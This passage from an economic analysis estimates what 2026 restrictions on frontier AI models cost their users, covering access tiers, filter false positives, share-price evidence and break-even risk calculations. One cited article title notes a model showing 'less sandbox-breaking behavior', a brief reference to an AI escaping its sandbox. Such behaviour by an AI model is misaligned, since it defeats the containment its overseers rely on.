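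An estimate for a country that imports all its AI should also leave the developer's profit out of S, since that profit is not part of the country's income.

### Customers who move to open-weight models

Some customers may not return after a closure. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models accounted for 69.1 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter that could be classed as open or closed. Wing estimates that US developers' share there fell from about 70 percent to about 30 percent in the year to July 2026. This fall can't be attributed to the June shutdown, because most of that year came before it and Kimi K3 arrived a few weeks after it. A better test would compare the later spending of customers who used Fable 5 during its first three days with that of similar customers who had not yet tried it.

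The US military's switch away from Anthropic is similarly ambiguous. During the shutdown, the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026), but the move began with an earlier dispute about military use of Claude. The department also said it would no longer rely on one AI provider, and other customers may have reached the same conclusion after June. The sales Anthropic loses this way are mostly a transfer to its rivals, but testing and maintaining a second supplier's models is a real cost.

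Ball argued in July that free, open-weight models also slow AI development by taking customers from frontier developers (Chizhik, 2026, *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* agrees that these models reduce the profits developers can reinvest and the price investors will pay for their shares, but still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the most valuable companies in the world. It considers this loss worthwhile because cheaper models spread AI through the economy and give people more time to solve safety problems.

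In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) disputes the premise, noting that the free operating system Linux copied many functions of Windows and that companies went on to build Android and much of the cloud-computing business on it. Stout adds that if customers still pay for frontier abilities, free substitutes are little threat, and if they don't, the abilities weren't worth the premium. This second argument is weaker after a forced closure, because the customers who switched never got to choose between the frontier model and the free substitute.

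### What share prices can show

An event study measures how investors change their estimate of a company's future profits when news arrives. The researcher first uses ordinary trading days to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is

AR = R − (a + bRₘ)

where R is the return on the company's shares, Rₘ is the return on the whole market, and a and b come from the earlier period. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days and multiplying by the company's market value gives the change in expected profits in dollars. If a $500 billion company falls by 3 percent on a day when its usual relationship with the market predicts a 1 percent fall, investors have marked it down by $10 billion.

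The method works badly for the 2026 closures because Anthropic and OpenAI were both private companies in June. A researcher could look at their publicly traded shareholders instead, but the effect would be hard to see. If a ban takes $50 billion off a developer's value, and a company worth $2 trillion owns 15 percent of that developer, the shareholder's stock should fall by less than 0.4 percent, well within an ordinary day's movement.

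Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because a restriction can raise a developer's value if it convinces investors that the model is unusually powerful. A fall in value may reflect fear of future restrictions, as the 9 percent drop among exposed Italian firms in 2023 probably did. Part of any loss is also a transfer to rivals, so the researcher should check whether their shares rose.

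No event study of share prices around the 2026 restrictions seems to exist. The closest substitute is a forecast by FutureSearch, which modeled Anthropic's finances during the ban and again after the government lifted it. The median valuation stayed near $1.1 trillion, while the pessimistic valuation for 90 days ahead rose from about $627 billion during the ban toward $720 billion afterwards. FutureSearch attributes most of the damage to the risk of something worse, and still counts some of that risk after the ban because the government had set a precedent. These figures are one forecaster's estimates, not market prices.

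Maryam Farboodi and Isaiah Andrews found that interest rates on long-term bonds consistently fell after major AI model releases up to September 2025, according to MIT FutureTech. In standard economic models, those rates should rise when investors expect AI to transform the economy soon, since people who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save. Investors therefore seem to have treated each release as a sign of slower or smaller change than they had expected. This result concerns growth across the whole economy, and a developer's profits could have risen on the same day.

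## Access tiers, approval lists and blocked requests

Under a full ban, every would-be user loses the extra value of the withheld model. An access tier or a filter allows some uses, so the loss depends on which ones. A program that admits 200 organizations might preserve most of the model's value or very little of it.

### Rationing by price and by approval

Suppose ten people want to use a model for a month. One values it at $10 more than the next-best model, another at $20 more, and so on up to $100, for a total of $550. The developer has only four places. If it charges $65 more than the next-best model costs, only the four people who value the model most will pay, and they gain 100 + 90 + 80 + 70 = $340 of value before paying the extra charge. If it draws four names at random, each place is worth $55 on average, and the expected total is $220. Six people go without either way. Economists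 call the $120 difference misallocation, the loss from giving scarce places to people who value them less.

Approval by a person or committee usually falls between the two. An approver who can spot the two keenest users but guesses at the rest would produce $280 on average. One who happened to choose the four least keen would produce $100.

Users may still prefer the lottery. At a price of $65, the four buyers keep $80 of the $340 and the developer takes the rest. If the lottery winners pay nothing extra, they keep the whole $220.

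A price also ignores how the use affects outsiders. Suppose the person who values the model at $30 maintains software for hospitals, and her work with it would save them $200 a month. She can't afford the $65, but an approver who gave her the $70 user's place would raise the total from $340 to $500. And if the person who values the model at $100 is a criminal who wants to break into computers, he gets access first under a price. These effects on outsiders are the main argument for approval, and developers now rely on approval almost entirely in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so price doesn't determine who gets Mythos.

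### How the real programs choose

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, its program for Mythos Preview, largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Potential damage is a reasonable proxy for the benefit to outsiders, but using it favors large organizations over a small team with an unusual need. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so the 200 it had admitted were at most one in a thousand of them.

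Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that in June the company still had no timeline for a formal program. In October Anthropic extended an existing scheme, which had covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense, and the US government helps review new applicants for Specialized Access. Anthropic may turn down an organization whose main business isn't defense, whose identity it can't confirm, or whose customers are mostly military, intelligence or police agencies. It also considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, which a firm can do little about except by moving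 to another country.

OpenAI started with a wider program in April, when it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Its later cyber models reached fewer people at first. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the May release of GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview. In August, the company split its Daybreak program into two tiers and gave only the higher one its more advanced cyber model (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In November, GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers (Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing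 alarm*). OpenAI seems to admit fewer users as its models get stronger, so an estimate based on the size of the April program would understate the loss.

For biology, OpenAI built a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. Its first customers in April included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, and OpenAI wanted organizations that were working to improve human health and had strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reported that only US companies could apply at first. Eligible organizations in other countries could join from June, according to Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work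 such as reading literature and planning experiments, and Research gives a limited set of organizations the newer GPT-6 model. Academic labs have their own plan, but only at US universities.

In June, the US government chose which companies could use GPT-5.6. Quartz reported that Altman told his staff the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement. An executive order earlier that month had called for a voluntary review process, but its rules were unfinished. Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the 20 approved companies were the ones with the most to gain. In the example, the result could be anywhere between $100 and $340.

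Little is known about waiting times. Since October Anthropic has aimed to answer cyber applicants within seven business days. Those who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more after approval, for a total of about two and a half weeks. One approval covers later models, so a firm should wait only once. Biologists waited longer. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers could join an access program in the coming weeks. In late August the program had enrolled only its first participants, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

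Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it turns down. In its application form for GPT-Rosalind, *Request access*, OpenAI says only that applicants it can't admit now may be eligible later. Even a full count of refusals would miss everyone who saw the conditions and never applied.

### Harmless requests that a filter catches

A filter like Fable's restricts requests instead of people, so the loss is

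loss = H × v

where H is the number of harmless requests caught and v is the average value each one loses by getting Opus's answer instead of Fable's.

Anthropic has published several changes in how often the filter acts but only one absolute rate, under 5 percent of sessions, which it gave when it launched Fable 5. In some of those sessions the filter correctly caught harmful requests, so the share with a wrongly caught request was lower. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that were probably safe, and wrote that it had made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

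| Date (2026) | Model | Published change in blocked requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Under 5 percent of sessions affected, for any reason |
| 1 July | Fable 5, new cyber classifier | More harmless coding and debugging requests blocked, no rate given |
| 7 August | Fable 5 | Biology down about 85 percent |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Cyber down about 60 percent |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Cyber down about 60 percent, biology down about 40 percent |

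The August figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the September one from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, and the November ones from Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Later figures put a rough limit on the damage from the July classifier. In September, Anthropic said its cyber safeguards wrongly blocked 60 percent fewer requests than before. The system card for Fable 5.1 (the safety report Anthropic publishes with a model) adds that they wrongly blocked fewer than Fable 5's safeguards did at its June launch. If 40 percent of the July level was below the June level, the July classifier raised wrongful blocks by a factor of less than 2.5.

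Multiplying the reductions together suggests that by November cyber blocks were about 16 percent of their July level and biology blocks about 9 percent of their June level. Both figures are rough, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and different groups of users. Part of the September fall came from a change in the rules, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software flaws and Fable 5 was not. Users gain from that change, but it doesn't show that the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The count also misses the continuing loss to a biologist who gave up on Fable in June, because she no longer sends it requests.

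The value lost on each request, v, may have grown while H fell. In November, Fable 5.2 still passed cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 had in June, although Anthropic had released two better Opus models since. The gap between the answers users wanted and the ones they got was probably wider than in June.

Test scores give some idea of v, and the loss from the same kind of filter varies greatly with the type of work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, Fable 5.1, which has stricter filters, scored 55.8, and Opus 5 scored 52.3. The filters therefore removed about 59 percent of the model's lead over Opus 5. On a test of scientific research in November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, 74.6 for Fable 5.2 and 58.7 for Opus 5.5, so the filters removed only about 4 percent of the lead.

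The loss also varies between users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags a request in 400 of 10,000 sessions. If each of the 400 users lost about 50 cents from a slightly weaker answer, the total loss would be $200. But if 100 of those sessions belong to security professionals who lose $40 each, and the other 300 users still lose 50 cents, the total is $4,150. The professionals bear 96 percent of it, which an average over all users would not show.

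The loss also depends on what the developer would have done without the filter. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, argues that the real alternative to Fable was Opus all the time, not Mythos for everyone. Anthropic says the same about biology, where waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. If a user gains $5 a month from Fable and the filter removes 5 percent of that, the filter costs her 25 cents a month. A two-month delay would have cost her $10, as much as 40 months of the filter. A virologist whose requests all go to Opus is no better or worse off than she would have been during the delay.

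### What it costs to be approved

Besides paying for access, approved users spend time on it and accept inconvenience. Anthropic requires its Defense customers to adopt phishing-resistant logins and to stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, by 15 December 2026. Until then, the keys expire every seven days. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, which some hospitals and law firms may be unable to accept. It is developing a system that stores the data on the customer's side, and some customers who already have an exemption can keep it until the system is ready. OpenAI checks each organization that applies for GPT-Rosalind, and approval of one university lab doesn't cover the university's other labs.

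Much of the cost of getting access is the same for a large firm as for a small one. Suppose that applying, changing login systems and getting legal advice costs $5,000, and that access is worth $240 a year per engineer. A firm with 500 engineers would gain $120,000 a year and apply, while a firm with ten would gain $2,400 a year and not apply, at least if it expected the model to be out of date within a year or two. The estimate should include the small firm's loss, even though nobody refused it access.

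One advantage of tedious applications is that they discourage people who don't much want the model. In the example with ten people, suppose that applying takes $16 worth of time and that the developer draws four names from those who apply. The three people who value the model at $30 or less don't apply. The other seven value it more on average, so the four places now produce $280 instead of $220. But the seven applications take $112 worth of time, which leaves $168, less than the original $220.

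In an emergency, identity checks can save more than they cost. The June order gave Anthropic about 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz. If the company had already known its customers' nationalities, Americans could have kept access to Fable 5 throughout the shutdown.

### Small firms and excluded countries

Start-ups and foreign governments feared exclusion from the beginning. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes security start-ups and allied governments finding only US corporations on the list of Mythos Preview partners in April. He expects access to stay scarce because developers fear misuse and copying and lack the computing power to serve everyone, and because the US government may come to use access as a bargaining chip in trade disputes. He argues that cheaper models won't solve the problem because firms need the best AI to compete.

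The next-best model may be worth less to an excluded firm when its rivals have the best one. A design company that loses a $100,000 contract to an approved competitor has lost far more than the value of the few hours the stronger model would have saved it. But most of that $100,000 is a transfer, since the competitor now has the contract. The world loses only if the work is worse or costs more. The estimated loss is larger if the competitor is foreign and the government counts only its own country's losses.

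Events since April support part of Leicht's argument. US organizations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5 after the shutdown, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still open only to some of them. But Project Glasswing spread beyond the United States in June, and the public got Fable 5. Leicht suggests that allied countries offer data centres cheap energy in return for guaranteed access. If they do, those subsidies are also a cost of withholding, which an estimate based only on AI users would miss.

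The order in which Anthropic grants access puts small security vendors at a disadvantage. In August Anthropic was working with its partners to build Mythos 5 into their security products, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October, a vendor in the verification program could use Mythos on its own code and apply to run it as a service for customers, but Anthropic was not yet accepting applications to build it into products. A start-up with a better scanner could lose its market to an approved rival before it could apply. Axios was referring to this kind of power when it called the AI companies kingmakers.

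### Defenders outside the tiers, and what the tiers save

Excluded security teams lose out, and so do the people who depend on their work. During the June shutdown, security leaders called on the government to lift the controls on Mythos-class models because, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the controls put defenders at a disadvantage.

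The disadvantage depends on how good the defenders' next-best model is. When Anthropic had its models look for 1,829 software flaws that others had already published, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 percent, a difference of about 150 flaws, Pogorelec reports. The gap may be larger for flaws nobody has found yet. One security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. A team without approval is worse off than the Opus figure suggests, because it has to use Opus with the safeguards on.

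The disadvantage also shrank during the year. From 21 August, 73 days after Mythos 5 launched, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have it scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model instructions, so an attacker with an account would find the model hard to misuse. In September, Fable 5.1 began to allow searches for flaws, which gave ordinary customers much of the same ability. Anthropic still withholds exploit writing, penetration testing (trial attacks on a system with its owner's permission) and scanning of compiled programs. A team needs the first two to find out which flaws an attacker could use, and so which to fix first.

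An access tier preserves some of the value that a full ban would destroy. In the ten-person example, a ban loses all $550, while a tier with four places preserves $340 if the users are chosen as well as possible and $220 if they are chosen at random. The preserved value can be much larger when the approved users protect other people. The engineers who maintain the Firefox browser have used successive Claude models all year to find flaws in it, and one of them, Brian Grinstead, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery rates of Mythos 5.1. Everyone who uses Firefox is safer as a result, including people whom Anthropic would never approve. The size of that benefit also depends on how long defenders have the model before attackers do.

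## A worked estimate of the loss

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what any of the 2026 restrictions cost the people they shut out. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, the September forum post, raised the question of how far GDP growth and AI ability would fall over one year, five years and longer if frontier training stopped. The nearest published figures concern investors. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion both before and after the June order, but lowered the chance of a stock market listing by then from about 88 percent to 78 percent. Anthropic priced its shares in November, so even that loss mostly disappeared.

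A rough welfare estimate is still possible for the Fable 5 suspension, which left customers without the model for 18 full days (13 to 30 June) and parts of the days on either side. In the second case below, which is hypothetical, the same order lasts six months and also covers Fable 5's successors, while Anthropic's Opus models and all rival models stay on sale.

An input is "measured" if it comes from records or a survey, "inferred" if it follows from measured figures by a stated step, and "assumed" if no data exist. All results are gross, meaning they leave out any harm the order prevented.

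### The ceiling, and one model's share of it

In July 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured US consumers' surplus from all AI tools at $183 billion a year, or about $9 billion over 18 days and $92 billion over six months. These are upper limits on the loss from withholding any one model. If we assume that Fable 5 accounted for 1 percent of the surplus, consumers lost $90 million in June and would lose $900 million over six months. If we assume 10 percent, the losses are $900 million and $9.2 billion.

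The ceiling may be too high. The blog post *What AI is actually worth* puts US consumers' surplus at about $25 billion a year, which would lower the 18-day ceiling to $1.2 billion. Most of that cut comes from dividing the survey average by seven, which a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell found to be the usual ratio between what people ask for to give something up and what they would pay to get it. This correction is more appropriate for a model that never launched than for one people already had. The post also deducts for substitutes such as Google Search, but respondents who give up AI tools keep Google Search, so their answers should already account for it.

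Usage data help narrow the range of 1 to 10 percent. The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 5.4 percent of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Since a little over half of American adults use AI, Claude's users are roughly a tenth of all AI users. A 10 percent loss would therefore mean that every Claude user lost all the value they get from AI, but they still had Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT.

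The other evidence is the number of people who pay for AI. Ordinary users needed a paid plan to use Fable 5, and card records suggest that about 5 percent of the 115 million US users pay for any AI service. Assuming a quarter of those paid for Claude, about 1.4 million people had access. Caoui estimates that a year of progress is worth $37 to $53 a month per user, so a three-month lead is worth about $11 a month. At that rate, 1.4 million subscribers lost about $9 million over the 18 days, or 0.1 percent of the ceiling. Even if they valued the model four times as much, the loss would be under half a percent of the ceiling. The 1 percent assumption is therefore better treated as a high figure. The low figure is zero, because Anthropic gave subscribers back most of their lost days in July.

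Better evidence would be Anthropic's own count of the subscribers who used Fable 5 in June and a survey that offered them money to give up only that model.

### What firms would have spent on Fable 5

*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year in May and $65 billion in July, or $129 million a day before the shutdown and $178 million a day after it. Without the order, June sales would probably have been between the two, so $150 million a day is a reasonable estimate. Businesses supply more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or about $120 million a day.

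Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports Fable 5's share of that spending, using purchase records from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. In its first month back, Fable 5 made up 6 percent of the tokens that firms bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of the dollars they spent on them. In a blog post, Willison (2026) lists a Ramp breakdown for July with Fable 5 at 8 percent. The ten models on that list add up to only 63 percent of spending, so 8 percent is probably too low.

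Data from Vercel, which runs a gateway that gives software teams access to many companies' models, give a higher figure. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts Fable 5 at 13.2 percent of all spending on the gateway in July and Anthropic at 65.1 percent, so Fable 5 made up about a fifth of Anthropic's sales there. Vercel's customers build software, and Ramp's sample also leans toward technology firms, so the share across all firms is probably closer to 8 percent than to 20.

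At 11.4 percent, Fable 5 would have earned $13.7 million a day from businesses, or $246 million over the 18 days. The low and high inputs give $150 million and $510 million.

These figures use July sales to estimate the sales lost in June. Vercel found that daily use of Fable 5 returned almost exactly to its level before the ban, which supports this method. It also found that nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had not used it before, but this doesn't show, as Vercel concluded, that the customers were different. Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June but all of July, so many more teams had time to try it, and all of the original teams may have come back.

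July sales could also understate what firms would have spent on Fable 5 in June without the government's intervention. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Hammond that data retention rules the government imposed had slowed the model's adoption.

Ramp's data offer a crude check on the price elasticity. In July, Fable 5 earned about 75 percent as much as GPT-5.6 Sol from Ramp's customers at about twice the price, so firms bought roughly three-eighths as much of it. If the two models were equally good, the elasticity would be about 1.4. Fable 5 was the stronger model, so it would have outsold Sol at the same price, and the true elasticity should be higher. With an elasticity of 2 and a straight-line demand curve, the loss to firms equals a quarter of the revenue, or about $60 million. An elasticity of 4 gives about $30 million. With an elasticity of 2, the constant-elasticity formula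 gives a loss equal to the full revenue, $246 million.

### What sellers lost, and the spare chips

Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. If customers had sent the same requests to Opus instead, they would have spent $123 million less over the 18 days. Assuming computing costs are 40 percent of revenue for both models, sellers would have lost about $75 million in profit. As with the customer who moved from Opus to MiniMax, the buyers' savings don't offset this loss.

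Some of the money appears to have gone to rivals. Spending on Vercel's gateway grew 27 percent in June, even though Fable 5 was unavailable for most of the month, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Hammond reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed that month, largely because of the restriction. Both facts fit such a shift, but the 27 percent is weak evidence because AI spending was rising so fast.

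The $75 million estimate also depends on Anthropic having had spare chips, which is doubtful. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's users complained of frequent outages and usage limits in the spring. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold yearly growth but was seeing 80-fold growth in the first quarter.

If Opus needs half as much computing as Fable 5 for the same request, the shutdown freed half of the chips that had been running Fable 5. Anthropic could have used them to serve customers whose usage it was otherwise limiting. Sellers would then have lost nothing, and the gains to those customers would have offset about half of the other firms' loss. The estimated total loss would fall from $145 million to about $40 million. Since chips were scarce, the actual loss was probably closer to $40 million.

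### How to avoid counting the same dollar twice

The loss has three parts, for firms, sellers and consumers, and several of the available figures overlap. Four rules keep them apart.

- A firm's willingness to pay for a model already includes its productivity gain. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month and works 4 percent faster with Fable 5, her firm gains $600 and would pay up to $600 extra for the model. Adding the two gives $1,200 for a $600 benefit. A productivity estimate is useful as a check on the demand estimate, but an analyst should not add one to the other.
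- Survey answers already include some work use, which adds about $9 a month to the median user's valuation in the Stanford survey, according to *What AI is actually worth*. A freelancer's subscription would therefore count twice if the analyst used the survey and all of Anthropic's revenue. This is why the calculation above uses only the 80 percent that comes from businesses.
- Revenue that moves to a rival, or to the developer's own cheaper models, is not lost. Only the fall in all sellers' combined profit counts.
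- A fall in a company's market value already reflects its lost profit, so an analyst should count only one of the two.

### The result

The first table lists the inputs for the June case. In the low column, firms lose 6 cents per dollar of revenue because the elasticity is 4 and gains to the customers who get the freed chips offset half the loss.

| Input | Status | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
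| US consumers' yearly surplus from all AI tools | Measured by survey | $183 billion | $183 billion | $183 billion |
| Share of that surplus lost | Assumed | 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Anthropic's daily revenue in June | Inferred | $129 million | $150 million | $178 million |
| Share of revenue from businesses | Measured | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fable 5's share of business spending | Measured in July | 8% | 11.4% | 20% |
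| Firms' loss per dollar of missing revenue | Inferred | $0.06 | $0.25 | $1 |
| Sellers' loss per dollar of missing revenue | Assumed | 0 | $0.30 | $0.40 |

The six-month case uses the third-quarter revenue rate of $184 million a day. The middle estimate uses an elasticity of 4, since firms have time to test other models. Anthropic launched Opus 5 in late July. It came close to Fable 5 at half the price, according to Fortune (2026), and soon overtook it in business spending. But Fable 5 still had about 11 percent of firms' spending on Anthropic in late August, so some customers evidently thought it was worth the extra money.

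| Loss in $ million | 18 days, low | 18 days, middle | 18 days, high | Six months, low | Six months, middle | Six months, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10 | 60 | 510 | 130 | 380 | 5,400 |
| Sellers | 0 | 75 | 205 | 0 | 920 | 2,100 |
| Consumers | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 920 |
| **Total** | **10** | **145** | **805** | **140** | **1,390** | **8,420** |

The middle estimate for June is $145 million, or about $8 million a day. The high estimate of the total June loss is less than the $0.9 billion that consumers alone would have lost under the 10 percent assumption. Both ends of the range are unlikely because each requires every input to be at its extreme.

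The six-month figures treat all six months alike, although the later months are the least certain. Competition was already lowering prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Estimating the loss as a multiple of revenue leaves out what customers gained from these reductions, but they were only about 3.5 percent of the quarter's sales, so including them would hardly change the result.

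Both cases omit benefits to outsiders, the X in the loss equation, because nobody has measured them. They may have been small in June, since Fable 5 already sent cybersecurity requests to Opus. Over six months, they could be larger than everything else in the table if the order also kept Mythos-class models from security teams.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from the middle case for June.

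| Input | Change | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the demand curve | Straight line with elasticity 4, to constant elasticity of 2 | $115 million to $330 million |
| Fable 5's share of business spending | 8% to 20% | $105 million to $245 million |
| Computing capacity | Scarce to plentiful | $40 million to $145 million |
| Consumers' share of the ceiling | 0 to 1% | $135 million to $225 million |
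| Sellers' profit margin | 40% to 80% | $120 million to $170 million |
| Anthropic's daily revenue in June | $129 million to $178 million | $125 million to $170 million |
| Consumers outside the US | None, to as many as in the US | $145 million to $155 million |

The demand curve is the most important input and the hardest to improve. According to Fortune (2026), the top 1 percent of spenders in Ramp's data supply about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. An average elasticity is a poor guide to how those firms would respond to losing one model. They do respond to cost, since they cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August.

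Adoption is easier to observe. GPT-5.6 Sol took 23 percent of the money that Ramp's customers spent on OpenAI models, about twice Fable 5's share of their spending on Anthropic models. If the withheld model had been as popular as Sol, the June loss would have risen to about $285 million. But frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September, Fortune reported, as firms moved work to cheaper models.

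Because Fable 5's sales were flat, it also matters less whether users learn each model from scratch, an assumption that changed the loss from a one-month delay by a factor of eleven in the earlier example. Fable 5 reached its share of spending within weeks and stayed there, so if benefits follow spending, an early month was worth about as much as a later one.

Consumers outside the US add little to the total loss, but foreign users greatly affect how the loss is divided among countries. The firms' $60 million loss already includes foreign firms, because Anthropic's business revenue is worldwide. Assuming half of that loss fell on foreign firms, an analyst counting only Americans would subtract about $30 million and keep Anthropic's lost profit. An analyst in a country with no frontier developer would count only that country's share of the $30 million, plus its consumers' loss. If Anthropic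 had been able to check nationality when the order came, and so had cut off only foreign customers, the worldwide loss would have been roughly half as large.

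## Weighing the loss against the harm avoided

The $145 million estimate of the welfare lost in the June shutdown leaves out any harm that the order prevented. If the order made a $100 billion cyberattack slightly less likely, the benefit may have exceeded the loss. To break even, it would have had to reduce the probability of the attack by 0.145 percentage points ($145 million divided by $100 billion). It would have had no such benefit if attackers could have done the same damage with other models.

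### The break-even probability

Let L be the loss from withholding a model, H the size of the feared harm, and Δp the amount by which withholding reduces the probability of that harm. Withholding is justified if Δp × H exceeds L, so the break-even value of Δp is L/H. In the worked estimate, consumers would have lost $0.9 billion over 18 days if Fable 5 had supplied 10 percent of their surplus from AI. For a harm of $100 billion, withholding the model would be justified if it reduced the probability by more than 0.9 percentage points.

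| Loss | Harm of $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $145 million (June, middle estimate) | 14.5 points | 1.45 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| $805 million (June, high estimate) | 80.5 points | 8.05 | 0.805 | 0.0805 |
| $1.39 billion (six months, middle) | Never pays | 13.9 | 1.39 | 0.139 |
| $8.42 billion (six months, high) | Never pays | 84.2 | 8.42 | 0.842 |

These figures are changes in the chance of harm, not the chance itself. Even if an attack is very likely, withholding a model is useless if the attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. In Anthropic's own test, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5, which supports this objection to the June order. A defender of the order could reply that the test covered only one task, and that if the harm was $100 billion, cutting its probability by 0.145 percentage points, about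 one chance in 700, was enough to justify the order.

Withholding a model can also increase risk, because defenders can't use it either. Suppose that releasing a model would raise the chance of a $100 billion breach by 0.3 percentage points because attackers would use it, and lower the chance by 0.2 points because defenders would. Withholding the model then cuts the chance by only 0.1 points, which is worth $100 million. An analyst who forgot the defenders would put the benefit at $300 million and wrongly approve a restriction that costs $145 million. The analyst should count the benefit to defenders only once, either here or in X, the loss equation's term for missed benefits to outsiders.

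A short closure may only postpone the harm. At a discount rate of 0.5 percent a month, delaying a certain $100 billion attack by 18 days is worth about $300 million. If the attack had a 10 percent chance of happening, the delay would be worth about $30 million.

When nobody can estimate H, an analyst can divide the welfare loss by the reduction in risk to find how large H would have to be to justify the restriction. If security experts think the June order cut the chance of a serious attack by 0.01 percentage points, the attack would have to cause at least $1.45 trillion in harm to justify the order. People who can't agree on the dollar value of a harm may still agree on whether it is that large.

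### Learning, irreversible harm and risk aversion

The break-even calculation treats withholding or releasing a model as a one-time choice, but a developer can often wait, learn more and decide again. Suppose a model would give its users $1 billion of value beyond the next-best model over its life, and there is a 2 percent chance that criminals could use it for an attack costing $60 billion. The expected harm is $1.2 billion, so a developer who could choose only once would withhold the model. But if a month of testing could show whether the attack is possible, at a cost of $100 million in lost benefits, the best choice would be to test first and release the model if the attack proves impossible.

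| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw the model | −$200 million |
| Withhold permanently | 0 |
| Wait a month for a test that finds half of such dangers | $291 million |
| Wait a month for a perfect test | $882 million |
| Release now and withdraw after $6 billion of damage | $862 million |
| Release now and withdraw after $2 billion of damage | $942 million |

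Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of being able to decide later. With the perfect test it is $882 million, because in 98 cases out of 100 the developer releases the model a month late and users gain $900 million. If nobody runs a test during the month, waiting costs $100 million and the developer learns nothing from it.

The case for early release rests on the last two rows. A developer that controls access to its model can switch it off after release, as Anthropic did within hours in June, and may learn more from real use than from tests. Whether early release is better than waiting depends on how much damage happens before the developer notices. Developers can't switch off an open-weight model after releasing it.

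*Radical Optionality* argues that governments, too, should keep their options open by preparing to respond competently to many scenarios instead of relying on uncertain forecasts of how AI will develop. Preparation can reduce the welfare lost to a later restriction, as a working nationality check would have done in June.

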